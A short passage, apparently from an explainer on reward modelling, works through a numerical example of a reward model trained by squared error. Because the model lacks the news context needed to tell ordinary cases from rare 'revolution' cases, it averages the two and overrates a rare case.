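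If a revolution occurred in 1% of the training cases, the score with the smallest average squared error would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. The model would recommend investing whenever it rained, including during a revolution, when its score would be too high by 108.9. More ratings would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not distinguish the two cases. An evaluator who had read the news could tell them apart, but the reward model could learn to do this only if developers added the news to its input.
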